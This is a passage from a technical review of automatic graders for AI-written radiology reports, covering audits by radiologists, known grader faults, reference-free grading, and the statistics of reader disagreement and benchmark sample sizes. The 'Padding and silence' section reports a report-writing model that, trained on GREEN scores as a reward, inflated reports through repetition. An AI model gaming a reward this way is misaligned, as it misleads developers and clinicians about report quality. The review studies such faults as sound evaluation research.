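| RadPref, significant | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT, all | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT, significant | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

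The single prompt did about as well as RadMatch in most rows and clearly better on all errors in CT reports, so splitting the task into stages doesn't explain RadMatch's lead over earlier graders. Much of that lead probably comes from counting errors, as the radiologists did. RadMatch and the single prompt both do this, while the earlier graders in the table mostly produce a score between fixed limits. Ostmeier and colleagues had already found that adding up GREEN's errors raised its correlation on ReXVal from 0.63 to 0.79, the same as RadMatch's.

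#### What the separate stages add

RadMatch is better than the single prompt at separating significant errors from the rest. The table shows the average number of errors per report. The single prompt's instructions covered only significant errors.

| Test set | Radiologists, significant | Radiologists, all | Single prompt | RadMatch, significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal | 1.17 | 1.64 | 1.69 | 1.17 |
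| RadPref | 1.36 | 2.64 | 2.29 | 1.40 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT | 0.77 | 2.64 | 2.40 | 1.15 |
| RadEval | 3.94 | 4.67 | 3.43 | 2.18 |

On the first three sets, the single prompt's count was closer to the total number of errors. On the CT reports, it correlated about equally with radiologists' counts of insignificant errors (0.46) and significant errors (0.42). RadMatch's count correlated at 0.17 with the insignificant errors and 0.45 with the significant ones. RadEval is an exception, because RadMatch counted just over half as many significant errors as the radiologists did.

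The other advantage is that a radiologist can trace every error to a pair of findings and reject it. In one chest CT report, RadMatch counted a feeding tube as an unsupported finding because the reference didn't mention it. The patient had a breathing tube, so the feeding tube may well have been there. A radiologist who saw only a count of four significant errors would have had to search both reports to notice this.

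### The clinician audit of RadMatch

In *RadMatch*, three radiologists reviewed the grader's decisions on 60 studies, 48 of them CT scans. Each radiologist took 20 studies and confirmed or corrected every match and error. They confirmed 98.5% of the matches and agreed that 93.6% of the flagged errors were errors of some kind.

RadMatch and the radiologists agreed less about which errors were significant. Of the 100 errors that RadMatch rated significant, the radiologists kept 75, lowered 21 to insignificant and rejected four. They also raised ten others to significant and added three that RadMatch had missed. RadMatch had therefore rated as significant 75 of the 88 errors (85%) that the radiologists considered significant. Its significant ratings were least reliable on abdominal CT, where the radiologists kept 43 of 61.

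These figures may be too favourable because the radiologists saw RadMatch's decisions before making their own. People often accept a reasonable suggestion that they would not have made themselves. Only one radiologist reviewed each study, so the audit can't show whether a second radiologist would have kept the same 75 errors.

### Replacing a reader with a model

Another way to test a grader is to substitute it for a human reader and measure how agreement changes. In their study of residents' breast imaging drafts, Verdone and colleagues measured agreement among the eight human readers with Krippendorff's alpha, then recalculated alpha with GPT-4o in place of one reader. They repeated this for each reader and averaged the eight changes.

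| Question about the resident's draft | Alpha with eight people | Average change with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Does it omit or add important findings? | 0.767 | −0.004 |
| Does it describe findings with the right terms? | 0.595 | −0.013 |
| Does the final assessment fit the findings? | 0.567 | +0.002 |

None of the changes was statistically significant, so GPT-4o disagreed with the readers about as much as they disagreed with one another. But this test is rather insensitive with a large panel, because replacing one of eight readers changes only seven of the 28 pairs. If alpha falls by 0.013 overall, agreement in those seven pairs has fallen by roughly four times as much, or 0.05. That is still small, but an evaluator should publish it as well as the change for the whole panel.

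Half of the panel were also residents, who agreed with one another less than the senior radiologists did. A model can match the level of agreement within such a panel more easily than within a panel of experts. GPT-4o's kappa against the majority view of the senior radiologists was 0.79 for findings, 0.55 for descriptions and 0.62 for the final assessment.

### Known faults

#### Miscounted omissions

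To test whether graders count errors correctly, Bologna and colleagues had GPT-4.1 insert one to three errors into RaTE-Eval reports. Each altered report had either invented findings or missing ones. With GPT-4.1 mini as the language model, GREEN's count correlated at 0.91 with the number of invented findings but only 0.75 with the number of missing ones. VERT's figures were almost the same. All the graders undercounted omissions when a report had more than one.

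On RadEval, most graders counted too many errors in reports with fewer than six errors and too few in reports with more than six. This makes good and bad reports look more alike than they are. A grader with this fault can still rank two models correctly, but the difference between their average error counts will be too small.

#### Longer reasoning and newer models

Letting a language model reason at length before it answers doesn't reliably improve its grading. Bologna and colleagues ran GREEN's prompt on RaTE-Eval at several reasoning levels. With Claude Opus, the correlation was 0.44 without reasoning, 0.45 at the low level, 0.36 at medium and 0.20 at high. GPT-5.6 Luna improved slightly, from 0.35 at the low level to 0.37 at high. In *RadMatch*, turning on Gemma's reasoning made grading nearly eight times slower and had no measurable effect on agreement with radiologists.

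RadMatch also gained little from stronger models. With seven language models, including GPT-6 Astra, its correlation with radiologists' counts of significant errors in CT reports stayed between 0.40 and 0.48. The correlation was 0.17 with a model of only 4 billion parameters, largely because that model often failed to produce a valid set of matches.

Training a grader on local examples can help much more, but the improvement may not carry over to other reports. Bologna and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-30B on about 1,500 RaTE-Eval examples. Its correlation on that set rose to 0.58, the highest of any grader in their study, but it reached only 0.19 on RadEval.

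#### Padding and silence

Developers sometimes use a grader's score as a reward when they train a report-writing model. The model may then learn to get higher scores without writing better reports. *RadMatch* cites a project that used GREEN this way and produced reports up to 2.5 times longer, mostly through repetition.

The RadMatch researchers tested this weakness on the 200 ReXVal candidates. Repeating the whole text of each report raised its GREEN score by 0.08 on average but barely changed RadMatch's error count, because RadMatch matches a repeated finding to the same finding in the reference. Adding three vague abnormal statements to each report made both results worse, lowering the GREEN score by 0.32 and adding 2.3 errors to RadMatch's count.

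A grader can also score an empty report above one that describes the image. On 150 chest X-rays, Schwartz and colleagues compared an empty report with one written by the model MAIRA-2. With ties counted as half, the empty report won 91% of the time on BERTScore, 55% on CRIMSON and 11% on GREEN. CRIMSON's result is partly deliberate, since it gives a negative score to a report with more weighted errors than correct findings, but BERTScore's result has no such justification.

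### Grading without a reference

All these graders need a reference report, which doesn't exist when a model drafts a report for a new patient. RadRef, which Schwartz and colleagues published in November 2026, compares the draft with the X-ray instead.

For each of 69 chest findings, RadRef prompts an image model, MedGemma-27B, to answer whether the finding is present and whether the chest is free of it. Using both questions helps because a model that tends to answer "yes" will give contradictory answers, which moves the estimated probability of the finding towards 0.5. A second image model writes five free-text descriptions of the X-ray, and RadRef raises its estimate if they mention the finding often enough. A language model then records whether the draft report describes each finding as present, describes it as absent or doesn't include it.

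For each finding, the draft scores the estimated probability minus 0.75 if it states the finding, 0.25 minus the probability if it denies the finding, and zero if it doesn't mention it. The table applies these rules to three findings from one of the study's examples.

| Finding | Estimated probability | If stated | If denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 0.80 | +0.05 | −0.55 |
| Widened mediastinum | 0.36 | −0.39 | −0.11 |
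| Pneumothorax | 0.02 | −0.73 | +0.23 |

RadRef gives more weight to findings that are relevant to the indication and to estimates far from 0.5. It then divides the total by a maximum for that X-ray, so a report misses credit if it leaves out a finding that the image model rates as likely. In this example, the radiologist's report described the effusion and scored 0.20 overall. MAIRA-2's report left it out, described a widened mediastinum and scored 0.04.

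The image model can be wrong, so a draft that correctly reports a subtle finding loses marks if the model gives that finding a probability of 0.3. Among 500 reports by radiologists, 23.4% scored below zero, which is worse than an empty report, and nobody checked whether the reports or the image model were at fault. Performance also depends heavily on the choice of image model. On ReXVal, RadRef chose the better of two reports on the same X-ray 73.1% of the time with MedGemma-27B but only 43.3% with the smaller MedGemma-4B, which is worse than chance.

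The 73.1% is close to GREEN's 73.9%, but it leaves out ties. RadRef gave different scores to only 61.8% of the pairs. With ties counted as half, its agreement was:

0.618 × 73.1% + 0.382 × 50% ≈ 64.3%

#### The reader study

Schwartz and colleagues then tested RadRef on the 200 chest X-ray reports mentioned earlier, which two radiologists had checked against the images. Each X-ray had one report by a radiologist and one by a model, shown in random order without labels.

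When the researchers ranked the two reports on each X-ray by omissions, RadRef's correlation with the radiologists' average was 0.295, compared with 0.386 between the two radiologists. The comparison favours RadRef and makes the gap look smaller, because the average of two readers contains less random error than one reader's count.

The results also depended on which radiologist served as the standard. The researchers compared model-written reports on different X-rays and measured how often each grader picked the report with fewer omissions.

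| Grader | Agreement with Reader 1 | Agreement with Reader 2 |
|---|---|---|
| RadRef | 64.1% | 53.0% |
| CRIMSON | 63.1% | 49.2% |
| GREEN | 61.0% | 53.4% |
| CheXbert-F1 | 64.2% | 51.6% |

All four graders did better than chance when judged against Reader 1, but none clearly did when judged against Reader 2. A study that used only one of these readers could have found that the graders work moderately well or that they don't work at all, depending on the reader.

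RadRef can't detect a wrong side, a wrong severity or a false claim of change, and it covers only the findings on its chest X-ray list. For CT, MRI or endoscopy, someone would have to build a new list and test an image model on it. For now, RadRef is better suited to choosing which drafts a radiologist should check first than to deciding that a draft is safe.

### Comparing reports on the same images

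Many studies calculate one correlation across all the reports in a test set. ReXVal's 200 reports form 19,900 pairs, but only 300 (1.5%) compare two candidate reports for the same X-ray. The rest compare reports about different patients, and a grader can order most of those correctly just by detecting which patients have more complicated scans.

Consider four fictional reports and a grader that simply assumes the longer report has more errors.

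| Patient | Report | Words | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly normal chest | A | 30 | 0 |
| Nearly normal chest | B | 28 | 1 |
| Several diseases | C | 120 | 5 |
| Several diseases | D | 118 | 6 |

The grader correctly orders all four pairs of reports from different patients. It gets both same-patient pairs wrong, ranking B above A and D above C. Its overall agreement is 4 out of 6, or 67%, even though it would choose the worse report for each patient.

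The same thing happens in real data. Schwartz and colleagues found that radiologists' error counts on ReXVal correlated with report length (0.546). BLEU agreed with the radiologists on only 45.1% of pairs from the same X-ray, but on 70.7% when the researchers pooled all the reports. In *RadMatch*, the candidate report's word count predicted significant errors on RadEval (0.24) about as well as CRIMSON did (0.23). On MetricEval-BodyCT, whose developers balanced report length, word count barely predicted errors (0.02).

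Pooling can also exaggerate the difference between good graders. On RadEval, RadMatch's lead over CRIMSON shrank from 0.27 to 0.10 when the researchers compared only reports on the same study.

Developers usually want to know whether one model's report is better than another's, which they can test by comparing reports on the same patient's images. A hospital that wants to find its worst reports each day has to compare reports from different patients, so it should check that the grader does this better than a word count.

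### Adopting a grader

An evaluator should test a grader on local reports before relying on it. *ReXamine-Global* (Banerjee, Saenz and colleagues, 2024) tested seven graders on reports from six hospitals in different countries. At every hospital, six of the seven gave significantly different scores when only the style of the reference report changed. Results from one American collection of chest X-rays may therefore not apply to another hospital's reports, and are even less likely to apply to reports on abdominal MRI or colonoscopy.

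The local sample should contain at least two candidates for each examination, preferably from the models the evaluator wants to compare. Two or more clinicians grade them under written rules. The evaluator then measures how often the automatic grader and the clinicians prefer the same candidate. An agreement of 70% has a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 83% with 50 pairs of candidates, and about 64% to 76% with 200 pairs.

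Two simple graders, a word count and a single prompt to a language model, should go through the same test against clinicians. If a complicated grader doesn't beat them, it needs some other advantage, such as producing a list of errors that clinicians can check. Adding a few altered reports also helps, such as an empty report, one with its text repeated, one with two findings removed and one with left and right swapped. These take minutes to make and reveal faults that may not show up in an average score.

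Once the grader has passed, the evaluator should keep the same version throughout, including the language model, instructions and settings. On the same MetricEval-BodyCT reports, RadMatch's average ranged from 2.2 to 2.9 errors per report across the seven stronger language models. Someone who changed the language model halfway through a project could mistake that difference for a change in report quality. Open models make this easier to avoid, because a company can change or withdraw a commercial one. If the evaluator changes the grader, they should regrade the old reports with the new version.

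Even a fixed version of a grader can give different answers on different runs. *RadMatch* graded the CT reports four times with the same settings, and the error count varied for 24% of them. The average moved by about 0.03 errors per report, so the paper treats changes above about 0.06 as more than noise. CRIMSON was less stable, and its score varied across five runs for 81% of the CT reports. An evaluator can measure this variation by grading the local sample several times.

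Clinicians should then audit the grader's individual decisions. They should list the errors themselves before seeing the grader's list, so that it doesn't influence them. The audit should include some reports that the grader called free of significant errors, to find any it missed. If clinicians reject a quarter of the significant errors it flags, as they did with RadMatch, the grader may still be good enough for comparing models, but a clinician should check each flagged error before anyone rejects a report because of it.

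## How grader disagreement limits what a benchmark can show

Clinicians' grades are the standard for testing both models and automatic graders, so mistakes in those grades limit what either test can show. The effect depends on whether the mistakes are random or shared among clinicians.

### Random disagreement and shared bias

Suppose several radiologists count the significant errors in the same candidate reports. One is tired and overlooks a wrong measurement. Another counts a borderline nodule as a significant error, though they would have let it pass the day before. These random mistakes make a difference between two models harder to detect, but they favour neither model and largely cancel when the evaluator averages many readers or many reports.

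Averaging over more radiologists doesn't remove a bias they share. If they all tend to overlook omissions, the average omission count from 20 of them will still be too low. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) points out that a bias common to everything being compared disappears from the differences. But that requires the bias to change every model's score by the same amount, which is unlikely if the models make different kinds of errors. Suppose model A omits three findings per report, model B invents 2.5, and the radiologists overlook a third of omissions but no inventions. They will count two errors per report for A and 2.5 for B, and rank A first even though it makes more errors.

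Good agreement between readers doesn't rule out a shared bias. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 summaries of news articles that three experts and five crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks) had rated for four qualities. Each panel's average ratings were reliable, at 0.71 to 0.96 for the experts and 0.82 to 0.83 for the crowdworkers, but the two panels' averages correlated at 0.07 or less. A language model's ratings correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers', so whether the model looked like a fairly good grader or a useless one depended on the panel.

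The crowdworkers' ratings were consistent, but they didn't reflect the quality of the summarising systems. Which system had written a summary explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings, but only about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers', no more than chance would produce. Hiring more crowdworkers would have made their average rating more reliable but no better at ranking the systems.

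Two panels of radiologists would presumably agree much better than that. But radiologists and the doctors who read their reports can want different things, as the radiologists and oncologists did when choosing between impressions. An agreement figure therefore means little unless the evaluator says who the graders were.

### What noise does to a correlation

The effect of random disagreement can be calculated. A reader's reliability is the share of the variance in their scores that comes from real differences between reports, and the rest is noise. "Real" differences are differences in the average score that an unlimited number of similar readers would give, so they include any bias those readers share.

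Take a reliability of 0.40, and set the variance of each reader's scores to 1. Then 0.40 of the variance is real and 0.60 is noise. Two readers have only the real part in common, so their correlation is:

0.40 / (√1 × √1) = 0.40

Now compare one reader with a perfect grader, which gives every report its real score. The perfect grader's scores have a variance of only 0.40, because they contain no noise:

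0.40 / (√0.40 × √1) = √0.40 ≈ 0.63

A perfect grader agrees with a reader more closely than a second reader does because its scores contain no noise, while the second reader's do. The noise in the first reader's scores still keeps that agreement well below 1.

In *Rho-Perfect*, Cumlin (2026) derives the same limit for collections in which some items have more ratings or more disagreement than others. The square of the limit should equal the correlation between two separate rounds of rating. Cumlin tested this by splitting the raters of speech, film and music collections into two groups. For one speech collection, the predicted correlation was 0.798 and the actual correlation was 0.801. For another, with much noisier ratings, they were 0.258 and 0.297. Cumlin suggests collecting three ratings each for at least 50 items before estimating the limit.

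Noise in the automatic grader lowers the limit further. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) calculates the limit as the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the grader's scores have a reliability of 0.90, the limit falls from 0.63 to √(0.40 × 0.90) = 0.60.

### Why agreement between readers is not a ceiling

Developers often compare an automatic grader's agreement with a reader to the agreement between two readers. The calculation above shows that a grader can exceed the agreement between readers. If two readers correlate at 0.40, a grader that reaches 0.40 has matched a second noisy reader, and a perfect grader would reach 0.63.

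On significant errors in CT reports, *RadMatch* reached an agreement of 0.45, compared with 0.40 between radiologists. The paper reasonably calls the radiologists' figure a reference level, but reaching it does not show that the grader has nothing left to improve. The two figures are too close to rank, given the uncertainty in the radiologists' agreement.

The limit of 0.63 is only an illustration, because the formula is for ordinary (Pearson) correlations and these figures are Kendall's tau. If the error counts followed a bell curve, a tau of 0.40 between readers would limit a perfect grader's tau to about 0.56. That figure is also rough, because real counts of significant errors are mostly small whole numbers with many ties. The formula also requires the grader's mistakes to be independent of the readers' mistakes. If report length affects both, for example, their agreement can exceed the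 limit even if the grader is inaccurate.

Schwartz and colleagues found that the grader CRIMSON agreed with radiologists more often than the radiologists agreed with each other. They measured how often CRIMSON and each of two radiologists picked, from a pair of model-written reports, the one that the other radiologist judged to have fewer false findings.

| Standard | CRIMSON | The other radiologist |
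|---|---|---|
| Reader 1's counts | 75.8% | 71.0% |
| Reader 2's counts | 76.0% | 57.5% |

Part of CRIMSON's lead probably comes from the scoring, so the lead doesn't prove that CRIMSON is better than a radiologist at finding errors. A tie earned half a point. A radiologist who counts no false findings in many reports produces many ties, while CRIMSON's finer scale produces fewer.

It is also unfair to compare an automatic grader's agreement with a panel's majority view to the agreement between individual people, because the majority view is less noisy than any one person's grades. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, four people graded 168 images, and pairs of them had an average weighted kappa of 0.531. The automatic grader scored 0.729 against their majority view, which makes it look far better than a person. Against each person separately it scored 0.532 to 0.581, about the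 same as another person.

*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) predicts the correlation between one rater and a panel's average by multiplying the rater's reliability by the panel's and taking the square root. When 80 people rated fluency in a second language, the predicted correlation was 0.60 and the measured one was 0.62. A perfect rater could have reached 0.99, far above the level of a single human rater.

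### What averaging readers gains

The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of several readers:

reliability of the average = readers × r / (1 + (readers − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one reader. For three readers who each have a reliability of 0.40, the formula gives (3 × 0.40) / (1 + 2 × 0.40) = 0.67. The last two columns of the table come from the square-root formulas above.

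| Readers in the average | Reliability | Correlation of a perfect grader with the average | Correlation of one further reader with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.57 |

Adding a second reader raises the reliability by 0.17, while going from three readers to six raises it by only 0.13. A larger panel raises an automatic grader's correlation with the panel even if the grader hasn't changed, so results from panels of different sizes aren't directly comparable.

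### Comparing two models

Readers can disagree widely about individual reports and still rank two models correctly, because averaging over many reports reduces random noise. The evaluator needs to know how many reports are enough.

Suppose model A makes 0.3 fewer significant errors per report than model B. That is a realistic gap: the two best models in the RadMatch audit of chest CT differed by 0.24. Both models write reports for the same scans, and the evaluator subtracts one error count from the other for each scan. Suppose these paired differences have a standard deviation of 2. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the 95% interval for the average difference:

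0.3 ± 1.96 × 2 / √scans

With 100 scans, the interval runs from −0.09 to 0.69, so model B could still be better. The lower end reaches zero at (1.96 × 2 / 0.3)², or about 170 scans.

Planning for 170 scans would be a mistake, though. If the real difference is 0.3, the measured one will fall below 0.3 about half the time, and the interval will then include zero. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the evaluator needs:

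(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² / 0.3² ≈ 350 scans

By the same formula, a benchmark with 100 scans has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.56 errors per report, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

Testing both models on the same scans saves a lot of work. If each model's error counts have a standard deviation of 2 and the two models' counts have a correlation of 0.5, the paired differences also have a standard deviation of 2. If the models reported on different scans, each would need about 700 scans.

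#### Adding grading noise

The standard deviation of 2 may understate the problem if it comes from careful grading by a large panel. Suppose a single reader adds random noise with another standard deviation of 2 to each paired difference. Variances add, and averaging divides the noise by the number of readers:

variance = 2² + 2² / readers

Miller wrote this formula for models that answer the same question several times, but it also applies to several readers of one report. The table shows what would then be needed for an 80% chance of detecting the 0.3 difference.

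| Readers per scan | Scans needed | Scans × readers |
|---|---|---|
| No grading noise | 349 | – |
| 1 | 698 | 698 |
| 2 | 524 | 1,048 |
| 3 | 466 | 1,398 |
| 6 | 407 | 2,442 |

When a single noisy reader grades each scan, a benchmark needs twice as many scans to reach the same precision. Having more readers grade each scan recovers some of the lost precision, but it takes more reading time than adding scans does. If readers' time is limited and their mistakes are random, it is better to include more scans and have each one graded once. If suitable scans are scarce, as with a rare disease, extra readers are the only way to gain precision.

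### When more readers help more than more scans

The table leaves out consistent differences between readers. One radiologist may always give lower scores to wordy reports, and another to vague ones. If model B is wordy, the first radiologist will see a larger gap between the models than the second will, however many scans they grade.

Suppose each reader graded an unlimited number of scans, and the difference they found varied between readers with a standard deviation of 0.2. A study with one reader would then have a margin of error of at least 1.96 × 0.2 = 0.39, which is larger than the 0.3 difference the study is designed to detect. Using four readers would halve the margin to about 0.2 if the evaluator already knew how much readers vary. Estimating that variation from only four readers would make the margin wider.

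Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, show how severe the effect can be. Their example is a planned study comparing two ways of displaying MRI scans to radiologists looking for a tear in the aorta. The study is meant to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.05 difference between the displays in the probability that a radiologist ranks a scan with a tear above one without.

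| Radiologists | Scans needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | More than 2,000 |
| 5 | 213 |
| 6 | 170 |
| 8 | 134 |

With five or more radiologists, adding radiologists reduces the number of scans needed almost proportionally, so the total stays at a little over 1,000 readings for each display. With three radiologists, even 6,000 readings are not enough. A conclusion about only the five radiologists in the study needs 126 scans instead of 213, because differences between radiologists no longer count as uncertainty. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four radiologists for any claim about radiologists in general, and ask researchers to state whether their claim is about radiologists in general or only those in the study.

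Evaluators who ignore which ratings came from the same person can easily find differences that aren't there. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated comparisons of two models using 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 when the analysis ignored who gave each rating, and 0.045 when it accounted for the same people rating many conversations.

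Pandita and colleagues found that the best way to allocate a fixed number of ratings depended on the data. For the conversations, most measures worked best with 40 or more ratings per conversation. For social media comments, one rating per comment was enough to compare accuracy. Earlier work they cite also favours more ratings per item, particularly when the aim is to reproduce the whole range of opinion rather than just the most common answer.

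For radiology reports, a sensible design uses one or two readers per scan but many readers overall. Each reader grades both models' reports for their share of the scans. All the readers should also grade a small common set so that the evaluator can measure agreement.

Reports can also be related to each other. ReXVal's 200 candidate reports come from 50 X-rays, so they carry less information than 200 independent cases. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one that treated every question as independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small, so the intervals would need to be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

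### What majority votes and consensus hide

A majority vote improves accuracy if each reader is more likely to be right than wrong, but readers often have less than an even chance of noticing an error. If three readers each have a 40% chance of noticing an error, at least one will notice it 78% of the time, but at least two will notice it only 35% of the time, so the vote does worse than one reader.

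Readers in Sharma and colleagues' chest X-ray study seldom flagged the same errors, so a majority vote would have kept fewer than half as many errors as the average reader flagged. Both the model and the original radiologists would have looked much better than a typical reader thought they were.

Sharma and colleagues expect that a majority vote would leave the gap between the model's and the radiologists' error rates about the same. The gap also changed little when their senior panel reviewed the critical errors, going from 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points. But the model's rate went from 1.5 times the radiologists' rate to 2.6 times, so a hospital that read only the gap would get a different impression of the review from one that read only the ratio.

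The rule for combining readers' votes can determine which model ranks higher. Suppose three readers judge the errors in two models' reports. Model A makes 21 errors that only one reader calls significant, and model B makes seven that all three call significant. Model B has fewer significant errors if one vote is enough to count an error, but model A has fewer if a majority is required.

| Rule for counting significant errors | Model A | Model B |
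|---|---|---|
| At least two readers agree | 0 | 7 |
| Average of the three readers | 7 | 7 |
| Any reader is enough | 21 | 7 |

Discussion also hides disagreement. The three experts in the news summary study rated everything twice, and saw one another's first scores before the second round. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.41 to 0.71. Some experts may have noticed real mistakes, but others may just have followed a colleague. Because the second scores are not independent, the formulas overstate their reliability.

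Consensus is the right choice when the question has a checkable answer, such as whether the candidate report names the same side of the body as the reference. When readers agree on the facts but disagree about their importance, the evaluator should instead report the spread, such as the share of readers who called each error significant. It also helps to show the difference between the models for each reader. If all four readers find fewer errors in model A's reports than in model B's, their disagreement about the exact number matters little for choosing between the models.

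### Is disagreement about significance really noise?

The calculations above treat every difference between readers as an error in measuring a true score. Some researchers reject this assumption for judgements of significance. Sharma and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement in their study to radiologists' different preferences and thresholds for flagging an error, and Pandita and colleagues cite researchers who argue that variation in human ratings reflects legitimate points of view.

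This argument is strong for significance. Whether an error would change the patient's care depends on the hospital and the country, as the follow-up rules for polyps show, so two radiologists can grade the same error differently and both be right about what would happen where they work. The average of their grades may then not match practice at any hospital, and there is no single correct score. The limit of 0.63 would not hold either, because an automatic grader trained on one radiologist's past grades could learn that radiologist's threshold and agree with them more closely.

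But the argument doesn't apply to all disagreement. The two readers in Sharma and colleagues' study who missed the possible tension pneumothorax made a mistake that would be unacceptable under any local practice.

If each radiologist grades a report only once, we can't tell whether they disagree because they have different standards or because each grades inconsistently. Having the same radiologists grade some reports again a few months later would help separate the two explanations. If they repeat their own earlier judgements but still disagree with each other, they have different standards, and the benchmark should report results for each standard. If they often contradict themselves, much of the disagreement is noise, and averaging their grades is justified.

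### What a benchmark should publish

| What to publish | What others can do with it |
|---|---|
| Every reader's grades from before any discussion, with a code for each reader | Recalculate agreement, try other voting rules and check whether one reader decides the result |
| The readers' specialty, experience and workplace, and the instructions they received | Judge whose opinion the scores represent |
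| Agreement for each type of error and for significance, with counts and confidence intervals | See which scores are too noisy to use |
| The average paired difference between models, its standard deviation and its 95% interval | Work out how many scans a new comparison needs |
| The number of scans and patients as well as reports | Check whether the intervals allow for related reports |
| Results for each reader, and whether the conclusions are about these readers or readers in general | Decide whether the ranking would hold with other readers |
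| The candidate and reference reports, and the images where privacy rules allow | Have a different panel grade the same material and look for shared bias |
| The automatic grader's version, instructions and settings, with scores from repeated runs | Separate changes in the grader from changes in the models |
| The score of a normal template | Judge how large a difference between models is |

The individual grades are the most valuable item, because others can calculate much of the rest from them but cannot recover them from an average. One public copy of the news summary ratings contains only averaged scores, so Narayanan could not have used it to compare the two panels. *RadMatch* sets a better example with MetricEval-BodyCT, releasing the reports, the radiologists' annotations and the scoring program to researchers who sign a data agreement.
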